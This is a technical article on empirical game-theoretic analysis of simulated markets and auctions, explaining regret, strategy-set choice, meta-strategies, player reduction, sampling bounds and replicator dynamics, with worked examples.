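# Empirical game-theoretic analysis with meta-strategies: how the choice of strategy set changes predicted market equilibria

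## Games, equilibrium and simulated markets

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for predicting how people or programs will behave in a market, an auction or another contest that is too complicated to solve by hand. An analyst builds a simulator of the market, writes strategies that traders might follow, runs the simulator with different combinations of those strategies, and records what each trader earns. The average earnings are the payoffs of a game, which the analyst solves for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader could earn more by switching strategies alone. Researchers have used the method since about 2000, mostly on auctions and markets but also on recreational games and computer security.

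The predicted equilibrium depends on which strategies the analyst includes. Simulated traders can only switch to those strategies, so a combination may look stable only because the analyst left out the strategy that would upset it. The main question for anyone relying on such a prediction is how often this happens and how an analyst could detect it.

### Players, strategies and regret

In a game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do, which may be as short as "charge the high price" or as long as a trading program. A profile assigns one strategy to each player, and each profile gives every player a payoff, such as a profit.

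Suppose two shops sell the same bread and each must choose a high or low price. Each cell of the table shows shop A's daily profit first and shop B's second.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A charges low | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A player's best response is the strategy that earns the most given what the other players do. A's best response is the low price whatever B charges, because it earns A 12 instead of 10 when B's price is high, and 6 instead of 4 when B's price is low. The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has exactly one, in which both shops charge the low price and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both charged the high price.

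Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each strategy. The payoff is then an average. Against a rival that charges the high price on half of all days, charging the high price earns 7 on average and charging the low price earns 9.

Analysts rarely find an exact equilibrium in a simulated market, so they need a measure of how far a profile is from being one. That measure is regret, the most a player could gain by changing strategy alone. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, define it for player i in profile σ as

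regretᵢ(σ) = max { uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) : s′ ∈ Sᵢ } − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's payoff, σᵢ is the player's current strategy, σ₋ᵢ is what everyone else does, and Sᵢ is the set of strategies available to the player. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player. When both shops charge the high price, each could gain 2 by undercutting, so the profile has a regret of 2. When both charge the low price, the regret is zero, as it is in every Nash equilibrium. If no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A small ε doesn't guarantee that the outcome is close to the equilibrium outcome. Two shops that each pick a price by tossing a coin earn 8 on average, a third more than in equilibrium, and their regret is only 1.

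The predicted equilibrium depends on which strategies the analyst includes in the set Sᵢ, even when customers and costs stay the same. If the set contains only the high price, both shops charge it and earn 10 each, and the regret is zero. If the analyst adds the low price, predicted earnings fall to 6 each. Suppose the analyst then adds a third strategy, which is to charge the high price but promise to match any lower one. If both shops make that promise, a shop that undercuts lowers the price for both and earns 6 instead of 10, so the high price is an equilibrium again, alongside the low one.

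### Two kinds of auction

Most of the markets that researchers have studied this way are auctions of some form, and two formats come up repeatedly.

In a sealed first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Bidding your full value leaves no profit even if you win, so everyone bids less than the good is worth to them, which auction theorists call shading. In simple cases, theory gives the right amount of shading. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and your rival always bids half of its value. If the good is worth 80 to you and you bid b, where b is at most 50, you win with probability b/50 and make 80 − b if you win. Your expected profit, (b/50)(80 − b), is largest at b = 40, half of your value. The same calculation works for any value and for either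 bidder, so both bidding half of their value is an equilibrium.

A continuous double auction is the format used by stock exchanges. Buyers post bids and sellers post asks whenever they like, and the exchange keeps the unfilled orders in a public book. A trade takes place as soon as someone offers to buy at or above the lowest ask, or to sell at or below the highest bid, usually at the price of the waiting order. A trader must therefore choose both a price and a time, and can cancel and try again as the book changes. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, describe it as the predominant mechanism in modern securities markets. They also list basic questions that remained open despite much earlier study, including whether simple traders that ignore the state of the market adequately model trading in these auctions.

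### Why theory and simulation each fall short

The first-price auction has a simple solution only under certain assumptions. Armantier, Florens and Richard (2008), in *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, point out that auction models usually have no closed-form solution unless the theorist assumes, for example, identical bidders, independent values and indifference to risk, and that these assumptions are often doubtful in practice. If one bidder draws its values from a different range than the other, there is in general no formula for the equilibrium. Economists can still solve that case numerically through a set of differential equations, but this may not be possible for auctions of several units at once.

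Hidden information and time both enlarge the set of possible strategies in a market game. Each player knows what the good is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for the other players' values, so a strategy has to cover every value the player might turn out to have. In a series of auctions, the bidders also learn something from each result, so a strategy must give a bid for every combination of own value and past results. In a continuous double auction, the history includes every order that anyone has posted, and dozens or hundreds of traders may be reacting to it and to each other. The full strategy set of such a game is too large to write out, and the full game is too complex to solve.

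A simulator can handle all of this because it only has to apply the rules of the exchange to whatever orders arrive, however many traders there are. Social scientists had long built such simulations, which they called agent-based models, and the pioneers of the method tended to avoid strict assumptions about rationality. Wellman and colleagues say the approach is too flexible. Some trading rules will produce a calm market and others a crash, and running the simulator doesn't show which rules traders would actually adopt. Equilibrium provides a criterion for narrowing the possibilities, by ruling out any outcome in which a trader could easily have done better by acting differently. A simulation needs some criterion of this kind before it can be used for prediction, although real traders are not perfectly rational, and Wellman and colleagues allow for approximate notions of rationality.

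### The empirical game and its three gaps

The underlying game is the full strategic situation, with every strategy that the simulator would accept. The analyst picks a manageable set of these strategies, often heuristic strategies, which are hand-written rules for bidding, trading or pricing. The empirical game is the game over that set, with payoffs estimated from simulation.

Wellman and colleagues give a small example in which three bidders compete for three identical goods, sold one after another in first-price auctions. Each bidder calculates how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The strategy set has three fractions, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. After 10,000 simulations of each distinct strategy profile, the only equilibrium in which no bidder randomised was for all three to use 0.3, and each then earned 51.5 on average.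 A bidder who alone switched to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one who switched to 0.7 earned 28.9.

In the same figures, removing 0.3 from the strategy set changes the predicted equilibrium. Bidding 0.5 then beats 0.7 whatever the others do, so the prediction is that everyone bids 0.5 and earns 36.8, more than a quarter less than in the three-strategy equilibrium. If 0.3 is allowed again, a bidder who switches to it alone while the other two stay at 0.5 earns 36.9. Everyone bidding 0.5 therefore has a regret of just 0.1 in the three-strategy game, a difference that could well be sampling noise. If the true difference ran the other way, that game would have two equilibria. The strategy set also includes no fraction below 0.3. In simulation, 0.4 earned 50.48 against two bidders at 0.3, so switching to 0.4 doesn't pay, but the figures don't show whether switching to 0.2 would.

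An empirical game can differ from the market it models in three ways. The simulator may misrepresent the market, for example by leaving out fees, delays or a group of customers. The chosen strategies are almost always a small part of those that traders could use. The payoffs are averages over a limited number of random runs, so they have sampling error.

The missing strategies are the main subject here, partly because they are the hardest gap to detect from within the analysis. An analyst can reduce sampling error by running the simulator longer, and can check the simulator against recorded data. But an analyst who simulates only three bidding rules cannot learn from more runs that a fourth would have beaten them all. An equilibrium of the empirical game has zero regret against the strategy set by construction, but its regret in the underlying game may be of any size.

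### Where the method came from

The idea of solving a game over a deliberately restricted set of strategies came from econometrics. The working paper *Empirical Game Theoretic Models* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 1998) proposed the "constrained strategic equilibrium", a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player may use only strategies from a restricted set, such as bids that follow a simple curve with a few adjustable parameters. The payoffs come from random simulation. Later authors usually cite Armantier, Florens and Richard (2000), a newer version of the paper, as the first statement of the idea.

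Their 2008 article gave the idea a mathematical foundation. It considers a sequence of strategy sets, each containing the one before, which together come arbitrarily close to every strategy in the full game. If expected payoffs vary continuously with the strategies and the full strategy set is compact (roughly, bounded and with no missing limit points), then any sequence of constrained equilibria contains a subsequence that converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game. This result does not bound the error for any particular strategy set, so Armantier and colleagues proposed practical checks. One is to compute the best response to the constrained equilibrium from the full strategy set and see how much more it earns. This gain is the regret measured against the full set, and they could calculate it for the smooth bidding curves of their auctions. For a trading program on a simulated exchange,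 the analyst usually cannot calculate the best response and has to search for better strategies.

Computer scientists arrived at a similar approach through simulation. Walsh's doctoral thesis, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001), contains the survey's earliest identified example of a published game model estimated by simulating heuristic strategies. Firms in the model bid in a combined auction that determines whether a supply chain forms and who takes part. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding rules from one adjustable family and looked for approximate equilibria among them.

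Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was building models of automated commerce. In 2002 Walsh, Das, Tesauro and Kephart published a study of dynamic pricing, in which sellers keep revising their prices, and of double auctions. It used up to twenty agents and three heuristic strategies. Wellman and colleagues credit them as the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation. They also used tools from evolutionary biology to study how a population of traders would shift between strategies if the more profitable ones spread. Much of the later work has the same design, with a few well-known trading rules, a simulator and a table of average payoffs.

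The term "empirical game-theoretic analysis" came from the University of Michigan. A National Science Foundation award to the university, with a budget starting in March 2005, already described computational tools for such analysis and listed spectrum auctions and deregulated energy markets among the intended uses. Researchers usually cite Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006) for the term. Much of the Michigan group's early material came from the Trading Agent Competition, where research teams' programs traded against each other in simulated markets. Such a competition produces good strategies but limited evidence about them. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman observed that a tournament follows only one path through the possible combinations of entrants, while each program's success depends on which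 others it meets. By rerunning the programs in other combinations, analysts could ask which would still do well after everyone had a chance to switch strategies.

### What the analyst does

An analysis starts with a simulator and a first strategy set. The set may consist of trading rules from earlier papers, one rule at several parameter settings, or meta-strategies, each standing for a class of detailed behaviour. There are usually too many profiles to simulate them all, so the analyst chooses some and runs each one enough times to average out random variation. The average payoffs go into a table, and an algorithm searches it for profiles with little or no regret.

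The analyst then holds the other players to the candidate equilibrium and tries strategies from outside the set, either written by hand or produced by a learning algorithm. If one of these earns more, the analyst adds it to the set, simulates the new profiles and solves the game again. This process repeats until the search finds no profitable strategy or the computing budget runs out, and readers of the published result need to know which happened. Where records of a real market exist, the analyst can also compare the predicted behaviour with what traders did.

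## Choosing which strategies the agents may play

The first strategy set can include policies trained by a learning algorithm, as well as published rules, one rule at several settings, and meta-strategies. A larger set tests a given profile at least as strictly, because giving each player more alternatives never lowers the profile's regret. The amount of simulation needed limits the size of the set. Ten interchangeable players can form 66 different profiles with three strategies, 3,003 with six, and 184,756 with eleven.

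### Published rules, families of rules and trained policies

Published heuristics take little work to set up, and they let researchers compare results across papers. They make most sense when they describe what traders actually do. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) took its four rules from earlier observations of Ethereum block auctions, in which firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the blockchain. Under the adaptive rule, a builder watches the highest bid and tops it by a small amount whenever its block is worth enough. Under the last-minute rule, a builder waits until rivals have little time to respond, but risks missing the close. A bluffing builder posts a bid that it plans to cancel, and may lose a lot of money if it fails to cancel in time.

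An analyst working from theory alone might have missed the bluff. But observed rules show how builders bid against their rivals at the time, and a builder facing these four rules might do better with a fifth. Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Competition to Centralization* that narrow, hand-written heuristics can oversimplify the interaction and lead to findings that don't match the real market.

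An analyst can turn one rule into a family of strategies by making some feature of it adjustable. In the earlier example of three auctions in a row, that feature was the fraction of value that a bidder offers. Comparing payoffs across a family shows whether agents have an incentive to raise or lower the setting. Wellman and colleagues also see a simple family as a baseline for measuring what more sophisticated bidding would add. The settings between the chosen ones remain untested, though, and estimating their payoffs from neighboring settings can mislead. For a lone bidder at 0.4 in that example, averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 gives 47.85, well below the simulated 50.48. Every bidder in this family also ignores the auctions still to come, however closely the analyst spaces the fractions.

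A trained policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the trader can see and returns an action. It can represent far more kinds of behaviour than a rule with one adjustable number, although no network can express every possible strategy. In several studies of double auctions, trained strategies earned more than earlier hand-written ones. Their main weakness is that training fits a policy to the opponents it trained against. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained pricing programs in pairs and then matched programs from different pairs. Without further learning, the new pairs could earn less than under ordinary price competition.

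### Five meanings of "meta-strategy"

The remaining option is to use meta-strategies, a word with at least five meanings in this literature.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses "meta-strategy" to mean a style of play. In its poker example, players choose between "aggressive", "tight" and "passive" instead of choosing each bet, and the analyst picks these styles because people often play that way. Someone has to turn each style into specific behaviour before a simulator can run it. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) does this by training a separate policy for each style in a game where agents cooperate to colour a graph.

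Wu and colleagues use "meta-strategy" to mean a range of values for a continuous choice. Each builder bids a fraction of the value of its private transactions. The three meta-strategies are the thirds of the range from 0 to 1, and for each auction the simulator draws a fraction at random from the chosen third. Luo and colleagues use the term to mean a category of pretrained policies combined with a rule for adapting them during play.

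In *Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models* (Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2008), players see only a noisy estimate of the payoffs, and a meta-strategy is instead a rule for choosing a strategy from that estimate, such as finding a Nash equilibrium and playing it. Kiekintveld's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (2008), uses the same definition.

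The fifth meaning comes from policy-space response oracles, a procedure that enlarges a strategy set by training new policies against the existing ones. Here a meta-strategy is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the policies found so far. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced both the procedure and this use of the word, and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) still defines it that way.

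From here on, a meta-strategy is a class of detailed behaviours that the game treats as one choice, such as a poker style, a range of bids or a category of adaptable pricing policies. A selection rule is a rule for choosing from noisy payoffs, and a mixed strategy is a probability mixture over policies.

### Coverage against resolution

Meta-strategies let an analyst cover a continuous choice with very few strategies. Suppose each of ten bidders chooses one of three meta-strategies, each of which draws a fraction at random from a different third of the range from 0 to 1. There are 66 profiles to simulate, and any fraction in the range can occur. Three fixed fractions would also give 66 profiles but would leave out the fractions between them.

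In return, the analyst gives up resolution. The payoff table holds one figure for each class in each profile, an average over whatever behaviours the simulator happened to draw. Let u(x) be the payoff to behaviour x in class C, given what the other players do. A player who could pick the best behaviour in the class, instead of leaving it to chance, would gain

max { u(x) : x ∈ C } − average { u(x) : x ∈ C }

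A maximum is never smaller than an average, so this gain is zero only when practically every behaviour in the class earns the same. An equilibrium in which players draw at random from their classes will therefore nearly always have some regret in the underlying game. This regret can't be seen in the payoff table, which contains only class averages.

A strategy set can also cover less than it appears to. Wu and colleagues say that their three classes partition the entire strategy space, but the classes partition only the fractions a builder can bid, and builders can vary other things. For example, a builder that raises its bid only when a rival overtakes it is not bidding a fixed fraction, so it belongs to none of the three classes.

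Averages are even harder to interpret when the members of a class differ in kind. Luo and colleagues illustrate their classes with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. One class contains rules that cooperate well with a familiar partner but that a hostile opponent can exploit. It includes both "always cooperate" and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Luo and colleagues draw one member from each class instead of averaging over them all, build a complete game from those members, and repeat the process with new draws. This takes many more simulations, but it shows how much the equilibrium depends on which member represents each class.

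Veliz (2016), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Game Theoretic Solutions When Using Abstraction*, compared two ways of shrinking a game, using more than 300 games with up to 20 actions per player. The first method kept the actions with the highest total payoffs and dropped the rest. The second merged actions with similar payoffs into groups, averaged the payoffs in each group, and played a group by picking any of its actions with equal probability, much as a simulator does with a range of bids. Players chose their strategies using games cut from 20 actions to five. In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, dropping actions gave better results than merging them for every solution method tested.

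This result is a reason to doubt that a class average reliably summarizes the class's members, but it doesn't show that meta-strategies are a mistake in market studies. Veliz measured how well players did when they relied on a reduced game, not how accurately that game predicts an equilibrium. Keeping the best actions also requires the full payoff table, and an analyst who had that wouldn't need to shrink the game.

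### A first-price auction with a known answer

The sealed first-price auction is simple enough to show how large the error can be. The earlier calculation gave half of value as the equilibrium bid for two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. With n such bidders, a bid has to beat n − 1 rivals. If they all bid the same fraction of their value, the chance of beating each one is proportional to the bid b, so a bidder with value v wants to maximise

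(v − b) · bⁿ⁻¹

and the best bid is v(n − 1)/n. With ten bidders, each therefore bids nine-tenths of its value in equilibrium.

Now suppose an analyst who doesn't know this formula divides the range of fractions into three classes, the low, middle and high thirds. In each auction, a bidder draws a fraction uniformly at random from its chosen class. With two bidders, the exact average profits are as follows, with a bidder's own class in the rows and the rival's in the columns.

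| | Rival low | Rival middle | Rival high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.4 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Middle | 23.5 | 16.0 | 9.8 |
| High | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

If both bidders choose the middle class, neither gains by switching, since 16.0 is the largest figure in its column. The average fraction in this equilibrium is 0.5, which is exactly correct.

But the low class is an equilibrium too. When both bidders choose it, each earns 24.4, and a bidder who switched to the middle class would earn only 23.5. The bidders offer a sixth of their value on average, and the seller receives about 12 per auction instead of the 33 in the true equilibrium. This false equilibrium exists because the game leaves out small increases in bids, which would be profitable. A bidder who leaves the low class must draw from the middle class, and will often pay far more than needed to beat a rival who bids so low.

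With ten bidders, the only equilibrium in which everyone makes the same choice is for all to choose the high class. Each bidder then earns 0.95 on average, while a bidder who switched to the middle class would earn about 0.11. The analyst therefore correctly predicts aggressive bidding. But the average fraction in the high class is 0.83 rather than the true 0.9, and the seller's predicted revenue is about 79 instead of 82.

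An analyst can find the gain from deviating within a class by letting one bidder choose a single fraction while the rivals draw at random from that class.

| Bidders | Equilibrium class | Average fraction | Profit from random draws | Best single fraction | Its profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Middle | 0.50 | 16.0 | 0.46 | 16.9 | 6% |
| 2 | Low | 0.17 | 24.4 | 0.27 | 30.4 | 25% |
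| 10 | High | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 43% |

Even the middle class leaves a gain of 6%, although its average is exactly right, because drawing at random is a poor way to bid. The gain is much larger for the false equilibrium, so the test correctly identifies the wrong prediction in the two-bidder auction. But the gain is largest with ten bidders, where the analyst had the right class, because profit margins are thin in a crowded auction and a random draw can easily give away most of the margin or lose to a slightly higher bid. A large gain within a class shows that random draws are a poor model of careful bidding, but not necessarily that the class is wrong.

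### Checking the classes

Three checks follow from this example: splitting the classes more finely, moving their boundaries, and testing individual behaviours within the equilibrium class. Wu and colleagues report that finer partitions did not change their results qualitatively, but they don't show the tests.

Finer classes don't always bring the prediction closer to the truth. If the analyst of the two-bidder auction uses sixths instead of thirds, the false low equilibrium disappears. But the only remaining equilibrium is the class from a third to a half, whose average of 0.42 is less accurate than the middle third was, because one of the new boundaries falls exactly on the true answer of 0.5. Fifths put 0.5 back in the middle of a class, and that class, from 0.4 to 0.6, is an equilibrium, but so is the one from 0.2 to 0.4. With ten bidders, moving from thirds to sixths creates a false equilibrium,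 because the class from two-thirds to five-sixths becomes stable alongside the top one, although it doesn't contain the true answer of 0.9.

An analyst should therefore try several partitions and report every equilibrium they find, especially if the conclusion depends on which class wins. In the ten-bidder auction, the partitions into thirds and sixths both support the conclusion that bidders offer more than two-thirds of their value, but neither justifies a claim about the exact fraction.

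Testing single behaviours requires far fewer new profiles than refining the whole partition, which can add thousands when there are ten players. If everyone uses the same class in equilibrium, testing a single fraction takes one new profile, in which nine players stay with the class and the tenth bids that fraction. Testing about ten fractions spread across the class, plus a few just outside it, is enough to show whether the payoff is fairly flat or has a peak that can't be seen in the average.

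If one fraction earns clearly more than the class average, the analyst can add it to the set as a separate strategy and then look for the best response to it. In the ten-bidder auction, the best response when everyone bids 0.86 of their value is about 0.88, and further rounds move the fraction up towards the correct value of 0.9. In the two-bidder auction, the same procedure starts from the false low equilibrium and moves the fraction from 0.27 to 0.34 and then 0.40, towards 0.5.

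## Estimating the payoffs and solving the game

After choosing a strategy set, the analyst fills the payoff table with average earnings from the simulator. Each run uses new random draws, such as bidders' values or traders' arrival times.

### The payoff table

With ten players and three strategies, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign a strategy to each named player. Most of these repeat each other if the players are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same strategies and would earn the same in the same position. It then matters only how many players use each strategy. To count the possibilities, picture ten dots for the players and two bars that divide the dots among three strategies. Each choice of two positions out of twelve for the bars gives a different profile, so there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66. For n players and k strategies, the number is

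(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

A payoff table has one row for each of these profiles. Wellman and colleagues estimated this full table for the earlier game with three bidders and three goods. The first three columns give the number of bidders using each fraction, and the last three give the average payoff to a bidder using that fraction.

| At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 | Payoff to 0.7 |
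|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | 22.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 51.5 | – | – |

The analyst finds the regret of a profile by comparing rows. If all three bidders use 0.7, each earns 22.0. A bidder who switched alone would earn 28.0 with 0.3 or 29.9 with 0.5, so the regret is 7.9.

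Checking one candidate equilibrium takes far fewer rows than filling the table. With ten players and three strategies, an analyst who suspects that everyone will use the same strategy needs three of the 66 rows, one for that profile and two for the profiles in which one player switches. A candidate that mixes two strategies takes 21 rows, 11 for the ways to split ten players between those two strategies and 10 for the cases in which one player uses the third. Analysts therefore often simulate small groups of strategies first, solve for an equilibrium within each group, and then test it against the rest of the set. This search tends to find equilibria that use few strategies and may miss others.

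In many markets, the players are not all interchangeable, so the analyst can divide them into roles, such as buyers and sellers, and count profiles separately within each role. Twenty interchangeable traders with three strategies can form 231 profiles. If ten of them are buyers and ten are sellers, each side can form 66 profiles, and any buyer profile can occur with any seller profile, which gives 66 × 66 = 4,356 profiles in total.

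### Replacing many traders with a few players

Even when each profile records only how many players use each strategy, the payoff table soon becomes too large. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, cite a study of continuous double auctions in which 16 traders and 14 strategies gave about 68 million profiles. The researchers in that study cut this to 2,380 by replacing the 16 traders with four players who each controlled four traders.

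The drawback is that when one of the four players switches, four traders switch together, but a Nash equilibrium depends on what a single trader could gain by switching alone. Wiedenbeck and Wellman give the example of agents who pay to create links in a network. A lone agent may gain nothing by adding links to an empty network, while several agents acting together could make the network worth having. The smaller game would then miss a real equilibrium in which nobody builds links.

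In their alternative, deviation-preserving reduction, each player in the smaller game controls exactly one trader when the analyst calculates that player's payoff. The other players split the remaining traders equally. With 16 traders and four players, one player controls one trader, and each of the other three controls (16 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 5.

Suppose that two of the four players use strategy A, one uses B and one uses C. To find the payoff to A, the analyst takes one trader using A, adds five for the other A player, five for the B player and five for the C player, and simulates a market with six traders using A, five using B and five using C. For the payoff to B, the market has one trader using B, ten using A and five using C. For the payoff to C, it has one trader using C, ten using A and five using B. One row of the reduced table therefore requires three different simulations. With k strategies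 and p players in the smaller game, the analyst must simulate

k × (p + k − 2)! / ((p − 1)! (k − 1)!)

profiles of the full market. With four players and 14 strategies this is 7,840, about three times as many as the older method needs but still a tiny part of 68 million.

If everyone uses the same strategy, the reduction involves no approximation. The analyst simulates 16 traders using A, and then 15 using A while one uses something else, which are exactly the profiles needed to check that equilibrium in the full market. With mixed strategies, the reduction can introduce error. If each trader uses A with probability one half, the probability that all 15 of a trader's rivals use A is 1 in 32,768. In the reduced game it is 1 in 8, because there are only three independent choices. The average number of rivals using A is the same in both games, so the more frequent extremes cause no error if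 payoffs are linear in that number, but the error can be larger the more the payoffs curve.

The method also works when players have different roles. The continuous double auction study *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) reduced a game with 25 ordinary traders and one market maker to a game with five traders and one market maker. A market maker is a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. With ten trader strategies, the reduced game required 7,150 profiles, whereas the 25 traders alone could have formed more than 52 million.

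Brinkman (2018), in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, checked the error in simulated stock markets with up to 216 traders and 13 strategies. He reduced each market to a six-player game. In the largest markets, each rival stood for 43 traders. After finding the equilibria of the reduced games, he returned to the full markets, held the other traders to each equilibrium, and simulated what one trader could gain by switching strategies. He then calculated a 95% confidence upper bound on the regret.

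With 216 traders he found five equilibria, and the upper limits ranged from 7.1 to 43.9. The highest limit in any of his markets was 73.5, with 66 traders. For comparison, he drew the traders' private values for a unit of the stock from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 2,200.

These limits include sampling noise as well as any error from the reduction. Brinkman tried to separate the two by comparing mixed equilibria with single-strategy equilibria, where everyone uses the same strategy and the reduction is exact. In the basic market where traders could hold only one unit, the limits were 13.5 for a mixed equilibrium and 14.4 for a single-strategy one. He concluded that the reduction's error "may be small" compared with the natural variability of the models. Wellman and colleagues describe the same result more firmly, as a statistical verification. Brinkman's more cautious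 wording seems right, because in the one-unit market with 216 traders the limit was 14.5 for the mixed equilibrium and 7.1 for the single-strategy one. The check also covers only the equilibria that the reduced game produced, so it can't reveal any that the reduction missed.

Analysts can also use machine learning to handle many players. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, trained neural networks on a small fraction of the profiles to predict each strategy's payoff against any mixture. The analyst can then keep the full number of players, but has to check the network's predictions near the proposed equilibrium.

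### How many runs are enough

Call a payoff's true value the average that the simulator would give after infinitely many runs. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within e of its true value, any equilibrium of the estimated game has a true regret of at most 2e. The proof considers one player who might switch strategies, and has three steps:

1. The true payoff from switching is at most the estimated payoff from switching, plus e.
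2. The estimated payoff from switching is at most the estimated payoff from staying, because the profile is an equilibrium of the estimated game.
3. The estimated payoff from staying is at most the true payoff from staying, plus e.

So the true gain from switching is at most 2e. This bound also holds for mixed strategies, because averaging payoff estimates that are each wrong by at most e gives an average with an error of at most e.

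In the other direction, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2e in the estimated game. An analyst who lists all profiles with an estimated regret of up to 2e will therefore not miss any true equilibria. Some profiles on the list may not be true equilibria, but their true regret is at most 4e. In the three-bidder game, everyone bidding 0.5 has an estimated regret of 0.1, so this result would rule it out as an equilibrium only if every payoff in the table were accurate to better than 0.05.

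Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also give the number of runs per profile that is enough to bring every estimate within e:

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2e²)

Here c is the width of the range of possible payoffs, K is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one estimate is off by more than e. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its expected value. The runs must be independent, but the players' payoffs within one run may be related.

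The table for ten players and three strategies has 165 payoffs, since a row has no payoff for a strategy that nobody uses. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants every estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Then m is 1,759 runs per profile, or about 116,000 runs for all 66 profiles. If every estimate is within 0.05, the equilibrium's true regret is at most 0.1. Getting every estimate within 0.01 would take 25 times as many runs, about 2.9 million. With six strategies, the original target requires 2,617 runs per profile, but there are 3,003 profiles, so the total rises to almost eight million.

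Tuyls and colleagues apply their version of the bound to published match results between three versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Each pair of versions had played between 63 and 133 games. One version beat the other two, so in equilibrium every player used it. The bound gives a probability of at least 0.78 that every estimated win rate is within 0.15 of the true rate. A player might therefore still gain up to 30 percentage points by switching versions, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful.

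These guarantees are often much looser than necessary. Wellman and colleagues show this in an auction game small enough to solve exactly, using only 20 runs per profile. The bound, in a tighter form that also uses the variance of the payoffs, allowed an error of about 5.6 in each payoff, but the equilibrium they found had a true regret of just 0.01. They also tried bootstrapping, which treats the recorded runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. For each profile, they drew 20 results at random from the 20 recorded, allowing repeats, and then recalculated the regret using the resulting payoff table. Over 50 repetitions, the average regret was 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72.

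Bootstrapping usually gives a more realistic figure, but it comes with no guarantee. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers. For example, a trading strategy might make small profits on most days and an enormous loss on a few, and 20 runs might not include a single bad day.

Analysts can also reduce the number of runs they need. In a simulated supply chain from the Trading Agent Competition, each run took seven hours of processor time, and profits depended heavily on how high customer demand happened to be. Correcting each result for the level of demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues instead sample in rounds and drop profiles that are very unlikely to be equilibria.

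The 2e guarantee covers only switches to strategies in the table, however many runs the analyst makes. It also does not account for the error from replacing many traders with a few players, or for any difference between the simulator and the real market.

### Finding an equilibrium with replicator dynamics

Once the table is ready, the analyst needs an algorithm to search it for equilibria. A common choice is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. The algorithm starts with some mixture of strategies and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average:

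new share of s = old share of s × [1 + α (payoff to s − average payoff)]

The payoff to s is what one player would earn by using s while everyone else follows the current mixture, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The algorithm calculates the payoff by weighting each row of the table by the probability that the other players' random choices produce it.

For example, suppose the three bidders start by choosing each fraction with probability 1/3. A bidder's two rivals then both use 0.3 with probability 1/9, one uses 0.3 and the other 0.5 with probability 2/9, and so on. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives averages of 38.8 for using 0.3, 37.2 for 0.5 and 25.5 for 0.7, with an overall average of 33.8. If α is 0.01, the shares after one step are 35.0%, 34.4% and 30.6%. The share of 0.7 falls toward zero first. As it falls, the advantage of 0.3 over 0.5 grows, and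 the process ends with everyone using 0.3.

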